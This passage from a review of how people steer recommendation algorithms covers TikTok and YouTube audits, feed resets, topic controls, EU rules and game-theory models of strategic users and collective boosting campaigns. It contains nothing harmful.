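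The change in ranking between 2021 and 2025 doesn't prove that TikTok changed how it weighs watching and following, because the videos, the interests and the length of the sessions also differed. Mosnar and colleagues ran most of their scenarios only once, with one pair of accounts. They call for audits repeated over time with the same method, which would make it possible to tell changes in the algorithm from these other differences.

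Masood and colleagues also finished collecting their data before TikTok's American service changed owners. If the new owners retrain the algorithm as planned, even recent measurements may describe a system that no longer exists. The broad findings, that watching brings more of a topic and skipping reduces it, are more likely to still hold than any particular percentage.

### Crowding out one topic with another

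Several people in the surveys and interviews tried to change their feeds by giving the system something different, such as a new genre or search. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, come closest to testing this tactic, though they designed their audit to study polarisation. They ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website, most of them for up to an hour a day over 15 days. Each account watched in full, liked and bookmarked any video that matched its interests, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

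One group of accounts first searched for and watched videos about a single divisive topic. After that, they responded positively to that topic and to any cooking videos that turned up.

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic over 15 days | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over gradually |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, but cooking led after five days |
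| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead, with cooking at about a quarter |

The flat-earth accounts are the best example of one topic displacing another. Their feeds had begun to fill with flat-earth videos, but cooking videos overtook them even though the accounts kept liking flat-earth videos whenever they appeared. A person who wanted to escape flat-earth videos would presumably skip them instead, which should make the change faster.

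TikTok recommended hardly any climate change videos to begin with, so there were almost none for cooking videos to displace. TikTok may limit some of these subjects or have fewer suitable videos to offer. Pecher and colleagues had no matching accounts that ignored cooking, so they can't say how much of the decline in any topic was due to the cooking videos. The tactic can also fail. After two weeks of engaging heavily with cooking videos, the US politics accounts still received mostly political videos. But these accounts liked politics as much as cooking, so a feed with plenty of both arguably matched their behavior.

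A second group of accounts began with 25 cooking videos and 25 on a divisive topic, and cooking soon dominated their feeds. After three days, the researchers used the accounts to search for and watch another 25 videos on the divisive topic, which had only a minimal effect. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, by contrast, 25 searched videos were enough to start a new account on a topic that soon took up more than a third of its feed. Searching may therefore work well for introducing a topic to a new account but poorly once another topic dominates the feed. That would help explain why *Haikyuu!!* kept appearing after the fan in the Chinese interviews had searched for another anime. The comparison is loose, though, because the fan used Douyin, while the tests involved divisive topics and used the website.

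### YouTube's controls

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), the largest test of user controls, reports what happened when real people rejected videos on YouTube. Ricks and McCrosky worked for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and sent Mozilla data about what YouTube recommended afterwards.

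As Mozilla explains, the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In four of them, pressing the new button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, it sent nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline rate of bad recommendations. The TikTok audits lack this kind of randomised comparison among real users.

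Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* reports that the volunteers' data covered about 568 million recommended videos and that the researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of them. Engadget gives the main results.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
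| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The two most effective controls may work better because they remove something. Blocking a channel removes an obvious source of similar videos, and deleting a video from the history may remove the evidence that led to the recommendations. Deletion is also the closest equivalent to the "unwatching" that Boeker and Urman found missing on TikTok. The two weaker controls leave the record in place and add a negative signal. This explanation is inferred from the results, since the study didn't examine YouTube's software.

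"Not interested" looks far weaker in Mozilla's YouTube study than in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok pilot, where it cut cooking videos by 84%. But the two figures measure different things. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos when they felt like it and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which could include watching similar videos. The TikTok accounts pressed the button on every cooking video they recognised. Someone who uses the button occasionally will probably get a result closer to Mozilla's, even if TikTok's button works better.

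The controls were also in different places, which may affect how often people use them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes YouTube as of August 2022, when "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were in a menu beside each recommendation on the homepage. Users had to open a video to dislike it. Deleting a video from their history, which was more effective than disliking it, meant going to a separate page, further from the feed.

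### Tactics that remain untested

A person who skips videos to steer recommendations may miss some they would have enjoyed, but an automated account loses nothing by skipping. The service can't detect this difference, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether the tactic is worthwhile. No audit has measured whether the improvement in later recommendations makes up for the videos a person gives up.

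The effects found in the audits also came from persistent use of the tactics. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts showed disinterest in 200 videos in a row, which is most of the 332 videos that users in Masood and colleagues' study saw on an average day. Many people who describe steering their recommendations have done it only once or twice. It is still unknown whether a single fast skip or withheld like has a noticeable effect.

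Other popular tactics have not been tested directly. Kaplan and colleagues mention TikTok's keyword filters and its option to refresh the feed, but they tested neither. Le and colleagues used the refresh option to give their accounts a clean start, but they reset the phone's identifying codes at the same time, so their work doesn't show what refreshing does by itself. The effects of taking a break from an app, following hashtags and unfollowing creators are also uncertain. So is the effect of reversing likes and dislikes, as one YouTube user did, because researchers have tried random liking but not deliberate reversal.

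Nearly all of this evidence comes from TikTok. Mosnar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Pecher and colleagues cite an audit of Shorts, but it tracked how recommendations moved away from political subjects and didn't compare ways of controlling them. No published audit appears to have tested whether skipping songs, withholding likes or playing another genre for a day changes what Spotify recommends, although listeners have described all three tactics.

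## Reset buttons and typed instructions: what platforms offer

Besides skipping and searching, users of large services can now change what they see by pressing a button that makes the system disregard their past behaviour or by editing a list of topics. Since October 2026, Facebook users have also been able to type requests. Nearly everything known about these tools comes from the companies that run them. Independent researchers have tested deleting videos from YouTube's history and pressing "Not interested" on TikTok, but apparently nobody has published a test of the resets or the typed requests.

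### Erasing the past

Instagram began testing a reset in November 2024. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) explains that a few taps clear the recommendations in Explore (the discovery page), Reels (short videos) and Feed (the home screen). Users keep the accounts they follow, but Instagram lets them review the list and unfollow any they no longer want. They can also review their advertising topics, according to MacRumors' *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start* (2024).

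TikTok had introduced a similar tool, called refresh, in 2023. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok said that a refresh shows people a For You feed "as if they just signed up", then learns from their new interactions. ChannelX, a news site for online retailers, reported that it does not change the accounts a user follows or their existing settings. Tom's Guide's *Bored of your TikTok For You page?* warns that a refresh cannot be undone.

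YouTube and Spotify have tools that can set aside particular videos, playlists or periods of use.

| Tool | What stops counting | What stays | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram reset | Earlier data behind recommendations | Followed accounts, unless the user drops them | Meta mentions no way to |
| TikTok refresh | What the For You feed had learned | Followed accounts and existing settings | No |
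| YouTube, deleting history | The deleted videos or searches | Subscriptions and likes | No |
| YouTube, pausing history | Viewing during the pause | Everything recorded before it | Yes, for later viewing |
| Spotify private session | Listening during the session | The existing taste profile | Yes, for later listening |
| Spotify taste-profile exclusion | Much of the influence of a chosen playlist | The playlist and the rest of the profile | Yes |

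A YouTube user who is about to hand their phone to a friend can pause their watch history first. If the friend's videos are already affecting their recommendations, they have to delete those videos from the history. Mozilla's study found that deletion reduces unwanted recommendations but doesn't eliminate them. Keeping the history off also has a drawback, because since 2023 YouTube has left the home page almost empty for people who have history turned off and little past viewing on record.

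A private session on Spotify also hides the listener's activity from followers, and it ends by itself after a long period of inactivity. The listener has to remember to start it before pressing play, though some researchers have proposed an automatic version. Listeners can exclude music from their taste profile even after they notice that it has skewed their recommendations. This option suits people like the Spotify engineer who wanted to keep playing ambient sleep music every night.

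How quickly a feed recovers from a reset is less clear. Meta says only that Instagram will personalise again "over time". A journalist at Android Authority guessed that users would see some random recommendations at first and then a quick return to their tastes. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues provides better evidence for TikTok. When new accounts searched for a topic and kept watching it, that topic filled more than a third of their next 200 videos. An average day's viewing in Masood and colleagues' study was more than 200 videos. If a refreshed account behaves like a new one, a person who returns to old habits could rebuild much of the old feed within a day.

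Followed accounts may help bring back old recommendations sooner after a reset. Following was the strongest signal in Boeker and Urman's 2021 audit, and neither Instagram nor TikTok removes follows automatically. Someone who resets Instagram to escape fitness videos but keeps following forty fitness accounts still gives the system strong evidence of an interest in fitness. But removing follows automatically would erase the part of the record that people built most deliberately, so leaving that decision to the user seems right.

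### Resetting a feed by hand

People who play unfamiliar genres to change their recommendations are trying to get the effect of a reset without a button. Unlike a reset, this adds new evidence but leaves the old evidence in place.

Diluting a listening history by playing other music can be slow. Suppose a listener has played 1,000 songs, 300 of them from an ambient playlist, and the service gives every play equal weight. To reduce ambient music from 30% of the history to 10%, the listener would have to play 2,000 other songs, which would take about 117 hours at three and a half minutes each. If the service let them exclude the playlist, the ambient share would fall to zero at once and the other 700 plays would still count. A full reset would also remove the ambient music, but it would erase those 700 plays too.

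Real services usually give recent behaviour more weight, so a feed can shift much faster than this. But the *Haikyuu!!* fan in the Chinese interviews, who searched for a different anime, still needed new activity to outweigh the old.

Changing a feed by deliberately playing or watching different things has some advantages over a reset. The change is gradual, so the user can stop halfway if the feed gets worse. The method also works on services that have no reset, and it can introduce a specific interest, whereas a reset only makes the service disregard past activity. But a listener who plays music they don't like adds false evidence to their profile, which they may later have to remove too. A user who resets accurately tells the service that they no longer want the old record to count.

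Parents sometimes do this for their children. A journalist at The Markup described visiting their son's YouTube page, with his permission, and choosing "Don't recommend channel" on objectionable videos. The journalist called this "hand-to-hand combat with the algorithm" and wanted a drop-down menu of recommendation systems instead, perhaps including one picked by a favourite mathematics or chess channel. None of the resets offers that choice, because they only erase what the system has learned about a person, and the same system then starts learning again.

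### Topic lists and filters

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics inferred from their activity. Users can add or remove topics and view sample videos for each one (RTTNews, *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*). Instagram first tested the feature on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

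The list may be as useful for seeing what the algorithm has inferred as for changing it. The people in the surveys and interviews mostly had to guess what the algorithm had inferred from a skip or a long view. An Instagram user who scrolls quickly past cat videos for a week can now check whether cats are still on the list. The check is incomplete, since a short list of topics can hardly contain everything the system uses, but it gives users better evidence than watching the feed does.

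The edits are also easier to undo than a reset. Someone who removes cooking and misses it can add it again without losing everything else Instagram has learned about them.

The list covers subjects, not sources. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out in the headline that it won't help users who want more posts from accounts they follow. Instagram has other tools for that, including a chronological feed of followed accounts and a list of favourites whose posts appear higher up. These are separate from the recommendations, so they don't tell the system what to suggest. Mangalam (2026), in *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*, reported that in June Instagram was also testing shortcuts to "Your Algorithm" within Feed and Reels.

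TikTok's Manage Topics is a coarser control that lets people adjust how often they see each of just over ten popular topics, such as travel, nature and sports. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) says the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". Someone who turns sports down and still sees a football clip therefore can't conclude that the control has failed. To judge whether it worked, they would need to know how many sports clips they would have seen otherwise.

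A keyword filter is meant to be stricter, because it blocks content containing a listed word. One of Vera and Ghosh's interviewees used one to block wedding videos, but some still got through. In June 2025, about two years after those interviews, TikTok announced Smart Keyword Filters, which use AI to catch similar words, including synonyms. The tool shows users which extra words it is blocking, and TikTok planned to let them select or deselect individual ones. TikTok also planned to double the number of keywords a person can add, to 200.

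The new filter might have caught more of the wedding videos in her feed. It would be less help to the Black student who found gay TikTok mostly white and had no word to block, and topic menus have the same weakness.

### Asking in ordinary language

On 13 October 2026, Facebook announced that users could describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that this works for the main feed and Reels, and that people can still add and remove individual topics. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

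The follow-up question addresses a weakness of the button, which records the same answer whether a user rejects a cooking video because of the recipe, the presenter, the loud music or the twenty cooking videos before it. Someone who can type "I like these, but not so many" has much less reason to skip a video they would enjoy.

Meta says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, interpret these requests and that recommendations adapt "within the same session", according to Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. Meta is more modest about how long the change lasts. When a user adds a new interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period, reports Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

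A temporary boost makes sense for a new interest. Someone who has just asked for pottery videos has no history of watching them, so without a boost the system would rank them below the topics that person has watched for years. By the time the boost ends, the person will have watched or skipped some pottery videos, which the system can learn from. An expiry date is harder to justify when someone asks to stop seeing a topic.

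Facebook's buttons have worked in a similar way. When Facebook introduced them in 2022 as "Show more" and "Show less", it said they would "temporarily" raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it, as Thurrott quotes. The buttons are now called "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), though "Show less" arguably described a temporary reduction more accurately.

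People can steer strategically with words too. A user who suspects that requests wear off, or that Facebook only partly follows them, might type "no politics" when they would be happy with a little. If the system took the request literally, it would make the same kind of mistake as one that treats a strategic skip as dislike. Some people will also avoid typing what they really want. The TikTok users in Haupt and colleagues' survey who avoided embarrassing videos probably wouldn't want to ask for them in writing. Threads, another Meta app, lets people make requests to its algorithm in a public post, which seems even less suitable for an embarrassing interest.

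### When a request conflicts with later behaviour

Meta says that it combines typed instructions with its existing signals. If someone asks Facebook for fewer disaster videos on Monday and watches one to the end on Tuesday, the viewing can therefore weaken the effect of the request. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that the request should usually take priority.

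Trattner, who researches news recommender systems, gives the example of a person whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads and watches everything they can find about it. They lose interest when the results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing them material about the illness. The system has recorded their viewing correctly but treats two weeks of worry as a lasting interest. Watch time doesn't distinguish the two, because people also finish videos that frighten them or that they are checking for errors.

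He therefore separates training a profile through behaviour from correcting it deliberately. If a correction is only one more signal, the user can't know when later behaviour will outweigh it. He wants platforms to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it, even if they read a related article. He also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and platforms to explain what they will show instead.

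A full reset removes the wanted interests along with the unwanted one, which later behaviour can then rebuild. The person in Trattner's example would lose their music and football recommendations to get rid of those about an illness, and clicking on one headline might bring the illness recommendations back.

The first argument for relying on behaviour is that it provides more data. When Meta (2022) introduced "Show more" and "Show less", it noted that direct feedback gave its engineers fewer data points to train on, while likes and other interactions "generate billions of examples". A system that relied only on instructions would have almost no information about most of its users. Trattner accepts part of this argument. He wants good defaults for people who never open the settings, and he would let a softer "show less" preference keep adapting to behaviour.

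People may also like the results of personalisation more than the idea of it. All three interviewees who turned it off on Xiaohongshu turned it back on. Requests go out of date too. Someone who excludes wedding videos after a painful break-up may be planning a wedding two years later and have forgotten the setting. A system that isn't allowed to learn from their new behaviour will keep hiding what they now want. Occasionally reminding users what they have excluded would deal with most such cases.

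Meta's research suggests that behaviour alone is not enough to identify users' interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that Meta showed in randomly chosen viewing sessions, asking how well the video just watched matched the person's interests. Meta compared the answers with its earlier rules of thumb for identifying interests, and users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches those rules identified.

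Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers. Agreement rose to 63.2%, and the share of true matches the system found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. The model still relies on behaviour, because it takes the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs and uses the survey answers to learn which of them reflect real interest. Direct answers are scarce, but a few people's replies can improve predictions for everyone.

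According to Meta's own figures, in a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The changes in ratings are what one would expect after training a model to predict survey answers. The engagement result is less circular, but Meta says in the same article that engagement can miss what people care about. The survey also covers only the video a person has just seen, not whether they want another one tomorrow, so it would not detect the user who loved the cat video and wants no more cats.

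Trattner's position is the stronger one for requests to see less. When someone has asked not to see a topic, a single view is weak evidence that they have changed their mind, and wrongly bringing the topic back can upset them. Requests to see more are different. If someone asks for documentaries and skips every one, continuing to recommend them for a month would serve that person badly, and showing fewer does little harm because they can ask again.

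### What the law requires

European law makes platforms offer some control, but much less than Trattner wants. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. The article doesn't require platforms to offer several options for ordering content, but if they do, users must be able to reach the setting directly and change it.

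Article 38 adds a duty for designated very large platforms and search engines, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which broadly means using personal data to infer what someone is like. This alternative does little for a person who wants a personalised feed with one mistake corrected. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

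The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls whose effects are swift, direct and lasting. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms have met their duties to protect minors. A control that lowers a post's ranking only temporarily seems to fall short of the recommendation that effects be lasting. A reset is harder to judge if the system starts relearning from the next video, because it can permanently erase the old profile and still build a similar one.

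In November 2026 the Commission was still preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, including work on unfair personalisation. Trattner sees it as a chance to add protections. He wants regulators to check over time whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The account-copying method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok could supply that baseline. Researchers could exclude a topic on one copy but not the other, play a single related video on both a week later, and see whether the exclusion held.

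## Models: what steering does to users and platforms

Audits show that users can change a feed, but not whether the better recommendations make up for the videos users skip to get them, or what happens to other people when many users steer. Researchers have studied both questions with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what others do. Their models are simple enough to solve on paper, so they show what steering can do under stated conditions, not how often this happens on TikTok or Spotify.

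### A game with a learning phase

The model that Haupt and colleagues built alongside their TikTok survey has three steps. First, the platform commits to a rule for turning a user's consumption record into a recommendation. Then, in a learning phase that engineers call a cold start, the platform shows a new user several types of content and counts how many items of each type the user consumes. Finally, the platform applies its rule to those counts and recommends one type of content from then on.

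Users know the rule, and each has a fixed probability of enjoying an item of each type. Consuming an item has a payoff of 1 if the user enjoys it and -1 if not, and skipping has a payoff of 0. Users who cared only about the learning phase would consume exactly the items they enjoy. Those who also care about later recommendations may skip items they would enjoy or consume items they dislike. Economists call this a signalling game because one party acts partly to inform another.

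Haupt and colleagues compare two kinds of platform. One interprets the counts by assuming that people consume what they like. The other anticipates steering and picks the rule that works best given how users will respond. Both have exactly the same goals as their users, so any harm in the model comes from misunderstanding rather than greed.

Suppose a platform takes behaviour at face value and recommends at least two types of content. If people care enough about the future, then (given some technical conditions) at least one user can gain by departing from honest consumption. Users as a whole do at least as well with a platform that anticipates steering. This follows almost automatically, because such a platform could always choose the same rule as a platform that takes behaviour at face value. But anticipating steering is hard, because the platform needs to know people's true tastes and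 most of its data come from people who may be steering.

The researchers suggest relying more on likes, follows and similar signals, because users can give these without changing what they watch. But people also steer with likes, as the music listener did by giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated.

### One user's choice

Suppose majority, mainstream and minority items each make up a third of the learning phase. A minority user enjoys nine in ten mainstream items, nine in ten minority items and no majority items, and values later recommendations twice as much as enjoyment now. The platform recommends minority content to anyone who has consumed at least one minority item or nothing at all. Everyone else gets majority content.

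The learning phase in this model is very short. An honest minority user consumes an average of 0.3 mainstream items and 0.3 minority items, which gives them 0.60 of enjoyment. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of consuming no minority items is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, and the probability of consuming at least one mainstream item is 0.26. The platform mistakes the user for a majority user when both happen, which has a probability of 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.19.

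An honest user therefore has a 0.81 probability of getting minority recommendations. These are worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.80, so they add 1.45 on average. A user who avoids mainstream items gives up 0.30 of enjoyment but is certain to get the right recommendations, because their record will either contain a minority item or be empty.

| Behaviour in the learning phase | Enjoyment now | Value later | Total |
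|---|---|---|---|
| Consume everything they enjoy | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Avoid mainstream items | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.10 |

Avoiding mainstream items is only slightly better for the user than choosing honestly. Honesty would be better if later recommendations counted 1.7 times as much as present enjoyment instead of twice as much. It would also be better if the learning phase were twice as long, because avoidance would then lose the user 0.60 and gain only 0.45. Steering helps users most when a platform draws lasting conclusions from very little behaviour, as it may for someone who has just opened an account or reset a feed.

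This is one user's best response to a fixed rule, not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the platform would also have no better rule, and no other user would want to change their behaviour. The treatment of empty records, for instance, makes sense only if the "minority" is nearly half of all users. If majority users enjoy all majority items and nine in ten mainstream ones, the minority would have to be about 42% of users.

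Haupt and colleagues present their own example of an equilibrium, but it doesn't work as printed. Its formula for the minority's size makes the minority more than half of all users, and its payoff calculation leaves the one-third exposure rate out of the exponents. The paper's EconPapers entry, updated in April 2026, still gives the original date of February 2023 and shows no revision.

The error affects one of the paper's conclusions. In its example, minority users avoid mainstream items and also consume minority items they don't enjoy, so their behaviour is more stereotypical than their tastes. The user in the table has no reason to consume items they don't enjoy, because avoiding mainstream items already guarantees the right recommendations. Survey respondents did describe watching dull videos from the "correct" category, but whether this improves their recommendations depends on the platform's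 rule.

### When a whole group steers

Haupt and colleagues prove a more general result about two groups with different tastes. When members of one group steer, they move their behaviour away from the other group's, so the platform overestimates how different the groups are. This can hurt the members who steer. One who kept steering would do at least as well, and possibly better, if the rest of their group stopped.

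If minority users watched mainstream items whenever they enjoyed them, a platform could learn almost nothing about a user's group from the fact that they watched one. Once all minority users avoid mainstream items, the platform can infer that anyone who watches even one belongs to the majority. Each minority user who avoids these items therefore makes it riskier for the others to watch them. The proof covers only two types of user, and a platform that distinguishes thousands of interests may behave differently.

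Personalisation may not be worth this trouble. If the platform in the example recommended mainstream content to everyone, the minority user could enjoy 0.60 in the learning phase and 1.80 afterwards, for a total of 2.40. Nobody would have a reason to steer, because their behaviour wouldn't affect the recommendations. This works only because nearly everyone likes mainstream content, and the platform would have to know that in advance.

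Minorities can also get poor recommendations when nobody steers. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a well-meaning platform that observes each person's tastes with some error. When a signal is unclear, the platform's best guess is that the person belongs to the larger group. If the errors are symmetric, meaning roughly that the platform is as likely to misread one group as the other, minority content's share of recommendations is no larger than the minority's share of users. In one version with bell-shaped errors, minority content's share falls as the errors grow, unless they are already very large.

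Other kinds of error can push minority content either below or above the minority's share of users. If 10% of users are in the minority, minority content can make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of recommendations. It reaches 20% when all minority users and an equal number of majority users produce the same signal, and the platform recommends minority content to all of them. Every minority user is then well served, but one in nine majority users is not. The paper takes the errors as given and doesn't model steering, but it suggests that minority users might exaggerate their tastes to make themselves easier to recognise.

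### Three remedies

The first version of the signalling game came with three proposals, one of which is to over-represent minorities. A platform would assume that a minority is somewhat larger than it appears in the data, for instance by duplicating some of that group's records before training the recommender. Users with unclear records would then be more likely to be shown minority content, so minority users would have less reason to avoid mainstream content.

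The harm falls on other people. In the worked example, suppose the platform began to recommend minority content to users who had consumed only mainstream items. The honest minority user would be safe, but majority users with the same record would wrongly get minority content. About 19% of majority users would have that record if they enjoy all majority items and nine in ten mainstream ones. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that total welfare may fall.

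They also propose that the platform promise users it will ignore some of what they consume. They call this an automatic incognito mode because it would turn on by itself for certain content, whereas users now have to start private sessions themselves. Mainstream content is the obvious candidate because it reveals little about anyone. Our minority user could then watch it without affecting their recommendations.

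How much this helps depends on what the platform does with people who have consumed neither majority nor minority items. If it recommends minority content to them, the user's total rises from 2.10 to 2.40. But a well-meaning platform would probably assume that such people belong to the majority, since their records contain almost no information and the majority is larger. The user's total would then fall to about 1.1, even with their best strategy, which in this case includes watching minority items they don't enjoy.

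Haupt and colleagues recognise that ignoring data can worsen later recommendations. They also argue that a promise to ignore data can't create new and worse equilibria, reasoning that narrowing a player's options never creates new equilibria. But in general it can, because it may remove the option that would have tempted the player away from a bad outcome. The proposal may still be good, but it needs testing.

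The remaining proposal is to change what people see in the learning phase. Early content should be enjoyable, to keep users happy while the platform learns their tastes, and it should also separate people with different tastes. These aims often conflict, because a hit that everyone likes reveals little about individual tastes, while a video on sheep-shearing would quickly identify its fans but bore most other people. The researchers favour content that is personal enough to be informative but that the user will probably like.

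### Steering as teaching

Haupt and colleagues connect their game to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model that Hadfield-Menell and three others published in 2016. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goals from their actions, assuming that the person is simply pursuing those goals. In the cooperative version, the person knows that the machine is learning and can act to teach it.

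The difference affects how the machine should interpret a person's behavior. A cook teaching a robot to make an omelette might crack each egg slowly and hold it up to the light. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that the cook likes cracking eggs slowly. Similarly, someone who skips a cat video they enjoy is teaching the recommender what the whole feed should contain, so the skip doesn't show that they disliked the video.

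Work on the cooperative model has mostly concerned one person and one machine. But a recommender learns from a very large number of people at once, so what it infers from one person's behavior depends on what the others are doing. This is how the harm within a group arises. Everyone tries to teach the platform accurately about themselves, but their combined behavior gives it an exaggerated picture of the group.

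### Better recommendations from worse data

Steering can help a platform by giving it information it would otherwise miss. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen and colleagues describe a film service that recognises only three kinds of people: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. A user who enjoys four in five horror films and one in five comedies doesn't fit any of these categories exactly.

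If the user clicks on everything they like, their first comedy click rules out the horror category, and the service classifies them as someone who will watch anything. It shows them equal amounts of horror and comedy, and they enjoy half of what they see. If they ignore the few comedies they like, the service classifies them as a horror fan and shows them 99% horror, and they enjoy about four-fifths of what they see. The service also benefits because it earns money from clicks, which rise from about half of recommendations to about four-fifths.

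The user and the platform both gain because both want the user to find films worth clicking on. The user has compensated for a flaw in the software by choosing the least bad of its categories. Cen and colleagues show that the platform does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one, as long as the algorithm stays the same and the two sides' interests are close enough.

The platform's records can mislead it when it wants to change something. They now show that this person never clicks on comedies, which is true only under the current algorithm. Suppose the platform considers showing less content that it classes as toxic, and some of the horror films fall into that class. From its records, it may predict that clicks will drop. But the user might start ignoring horror and clicking on comedies, and Cen and colleagues construct a case in which clicks would rise.

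The error can be large even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can represent people's behaviour in fine detail, because a tiny change may make a different way of steering worthwhile. With naive users, by contrast, a sufficiently detailed model lets the platform predict the effect of a well-behaved new algorithm as accurately as it likes. The proofs show that large errors exist for some combination of tastes and algorithms, but not that they are common.

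More detailed categories can backfire too. If the film service adds a category for people who watch only slasher films, the horror fan's selective clicks might fit that category best. The platform would then describe the fan's behaviour more accurately but might produce a feed they hate. The fan would have to find another way to steer, perhaps with fewer clicks.

A randomised trial avoids part of this difficulty, because users respond to the new algorithm and the company doesn't have to predict what they will do. But the company can still misinterpret their response. Suppose people with the old feed enjoy 60 of every 100 videos and like 10. A new feed is more repetitive, so people enjoy only 50 and sincerely like 8. They also notice that the feed is narrowing and like 6 more videos from topics they are afraid of losing, whether or not they enjoy those videos.

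Likes have risen from 10 to 14 per 100 videos while enjoyment has fallen. A company that judged the trial by likes would adopt the worse feed and might then train its next recommender on the extra likes. The numbers are invented, but the music-player experiment shows that likes and dislikes can change this much for reasons unrelated to quality. Asking users how much they enjoyed the videos would help the company notice that the new feed was worse.

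### Making steering unnecessary

Cen and colleagues want platforms to remove the reason for steering. They call an algorithm trustworthy if a user can't gain by steering it and gets at least some minimum payoff from behaving naively. The second condition is necessary because a service that recommended only videos everyone hates would meet the first.

In this model, steering has three causes. The platform may have no category that fits the person, as with the horror fan. It may lack information that only the user has, such as whether they are shopping for everyday clothes or for a wedding. Or it may overreact, so that one click brings many similar posts. Waiting longer before using new data wouldn't help, because users care about the feed they will eventually have.

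Offering a choice of algorithms addresses the second cause fairly directly. A person who picks a "wedding" feed for an afternoon doesn't have to worry about how those clicks will affect their usual feed. For the first cause, Cen and colleagues recommend easy ways to give feedback, which would show the platform which users it is failing to understand. Because steering takes effort, a platform doesn't have to eliminate every gain from it, only make the gain smaller than the effort.

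### Users who act together

The models so far concern users who want to improve their own feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* examines users who interact with content they don't personally want so that the system will recommend it to others. The paper cites TikTok campaigns to promote Black creators and books by marginalised authors.

Its model builds on how recommenders learn about one person from other people. The platform has a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and it summarises the table as a few common patterns of taste. To save effort, it drops the weaker patterns. If a small group's tastes are very different from everyone else's, the platform may drop that group's pattern and recommend popular items its members don't like.

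A campaign can change this. In an invented example, a hundred people rate a popular book 1, and nine others rate a niche book 1. The strength of each pattern (its "singular value") is the square root of the number of people who share it, so the popular pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche one 3. The platform drops patterns weaker than 4.5. Some of the hundred now also rate the niche book, at 0.9 so that the popular book stays their favourite.

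| Popular-book readers who join in | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the nine niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | The popular book |
| 30 | 4.9 | The niche book |
| 80 | 3.7 | The popular book |
| 100 | 2.2 | The popular book |

Thirty participants are enough to keep the niche pattern in the system, but eighty are too many. When nearly everyone who rates the popular book also rates the niche one, the two books look like a single taste, and the nine people who like only the niche book become harder to distinguish. For the same reason, the paper's conditions for success require enough boosting to make the niche item visible but also account for its overlap with popular items that the participants rate highly. The paper includes a method for calculating how strongly to boost an item, though participants would need at least rough estimates of everyone's tastes and of the platform's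 cut-off.

The paper also reports a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. A recommender based on a language model was trained on the histories of 85,238 users and tested on others. In the campaign, 80% of the readers of the most popular books each added one book by one of ten little-known authors, along with some of those authors' earlier work. The recommender chose two books out of four for each test user.

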